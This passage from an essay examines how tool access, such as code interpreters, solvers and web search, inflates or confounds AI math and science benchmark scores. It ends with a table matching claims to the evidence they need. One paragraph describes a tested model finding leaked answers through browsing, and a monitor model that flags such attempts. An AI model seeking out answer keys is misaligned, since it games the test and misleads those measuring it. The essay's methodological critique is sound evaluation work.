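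Giving a model a Python interpreter may raise its scores by making the test easier. When OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, it reported that, with Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% and o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. OpenAI wrote that access to a computer "meaningfully reduces the difficulty" of the exam, and that readers should not compare these scores with those of models without tools.

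Later that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the same exam without tools, and it repeated the warning. Anyone who ignored the warning would conclude that GPT-5 was worse at mathematics than o4-mini, a smaller and older model.

Even a correctly labelled chart can mislead. OpenAI charted the scores of its two gpt-oss models on AIME with tools, including a code interpreter, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, without tools. On the 2025 AIME, the smaller model scored 98.7% and the larger one 97.9%. On the science questions, the larger model led, 80.1% to 71.5%. These scores don't establish that size matters for science but not for mathematics. The interpreter was available only in the mathematics test, where it may have made up for the smaller model's weaknesses, and both models scored so close to 100% on that test that there was little room for a difference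 to appear.

Measuring what a tool contributes requires scores for the same model with and without it. Beebom reports that o3 scored 20.32% without tools and 24.9% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME without tools and 100% when it could run code, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% without tools. By then this exam could no longer show whether a leading model benefited from a solver, because there was no room left to improve.

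"With tools" can also mean different things. A Python interpreter can do a calculation, whereas a web search may find the answer itself. The danger is the same as with the leaked solutions in the MIT study, except that here the model finds the leak. OpenAI tried to prevent this in its 2025 tests with browsing by blocking some websites and having another model monitor every attempt. It counted an attempt as wrong if the monitor flagged it as suspicious, for example because the tested model had opened a page that existed mainly to give the answer.

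In 2026, developers still don't always state whether a model had access to tools during a benchmark. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, without specifying whether the model could run code. The result is impressive either way, but it doesn't show how well the model would do without a solver. Other figures published with the launch do state this condition. A commentary by the technology company noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reproduces a row for Humanity's Last Exam labelled "with tools", in which Astra has 57.2% and three Anthropic models have between 63.6% and 65.0%.

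The commentary also discusses a score that rose from 63 to 99 after a change to the adapter, the software that connects the model to the test. It accepts both figures as legitimate and argues that each describes a complete system. It objects to quoting either figure without the configuration that produced it. The same reasoning applies to a solver, which can change a score just as much while the model stays the same.

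Academic researchers have less reason to report only the better figure. The studies of symbolic algebra and SageMath in the previous section tested the same models with and without a solver, so they could show that its benefit varied between models.

### The case for testing what people use

There is still a good argument for reporting tool-enabled scores. Most people who ask a model for an integral want the right answer and don't mind whether the model or a library found it. If the product they use includes an interpreter, a test without one underestimates the help they will get. OpenAI defends its browsing results this way, calling them representative of "the ChatGPT user experience". It also trained o3 and o4-mini to decide when to use tools, so removing the tools takes away something they were trained to use.

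This argument supports a claim about a product at a particular time. OpenAI warns that its search settings may change, and that developers who use its models through their own software may get different results because that service uses a different search engine. o3 and o4-mini are no longer available in ChatGPT. The tool-free score is the relevant one for a person whose version of the model has no interpreter.

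The argument also doesn't justify using the answer key to decide when to retry. Someone with a real problem usually has no answer key and would not know which of six programs to believe. One way to use several attempts without a key is "consensus", which takes the model's most frequent answer. OpenAI also reports that o4-mini scored 100% on the 2025 AIME this way, with eight answers per question. A user could do the same, although eight runs cost more than one.

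### Matching the comparison to the claim

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A product answers questions of a certain kind | Its tool-enabled score on a random sample, with the exclusions and number of attempts stated |
| One model is better than another | Scores for both with the same tools, prompts and number of attempts |
| A solver improves a model's results | Scores for the same model with and without it, with equal time to work |
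| A model can carry out the mathematics | Its tool-free score on questions that are not in its training data |
| A model formulates problems correctly | Expert marking of its programs, or scores with two solvers of known strength |
| A model can justify its answers | Proofs that people mark or a proof assistant checks |
| A model can cope with variants | Scores before and after a perturbation, with the solver's own scores on both sets |
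| A system performs at human level | Scores for people on the same questions, with the same tools and chances to retry |

The solver's own scores matter for perturbed problems because changing a problem may make it harder to calculate, as SymPy's results on the altered algebra problems suggest.

Using two solvers can separate formulation from solving without anyone having to read thousands of programs. If the first solver succeeds with probability s₁ and the second with probability s₂, and lucky answers are equally common with both, the formula at the start of the section gives

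A₁ − A₂ = f·(s₁ − s₂)

In that example, the scores differ by 77 − 49 = 28 points, and the solvers' success rates on correct formulations, s₁ and s₂, differ by 95 − 60 = 35 points. Dividing 28 by 35 gives 0.8, the model's true rate of correct formulation. Researchers could measure s₁ and s₂ by giving both solvers expert-written formulations of the same problems.

This works only if the model's correct formulations are about as easy for the solvers as the experts' are. The estimate is also an average, so a model could reach 0.8 by formulating every word problem correctly and failing on every question that asks for a derivative from the definition. Researchers would need a separate estimate for each type of problem, and enough problems of each type to make each estimate reliable.
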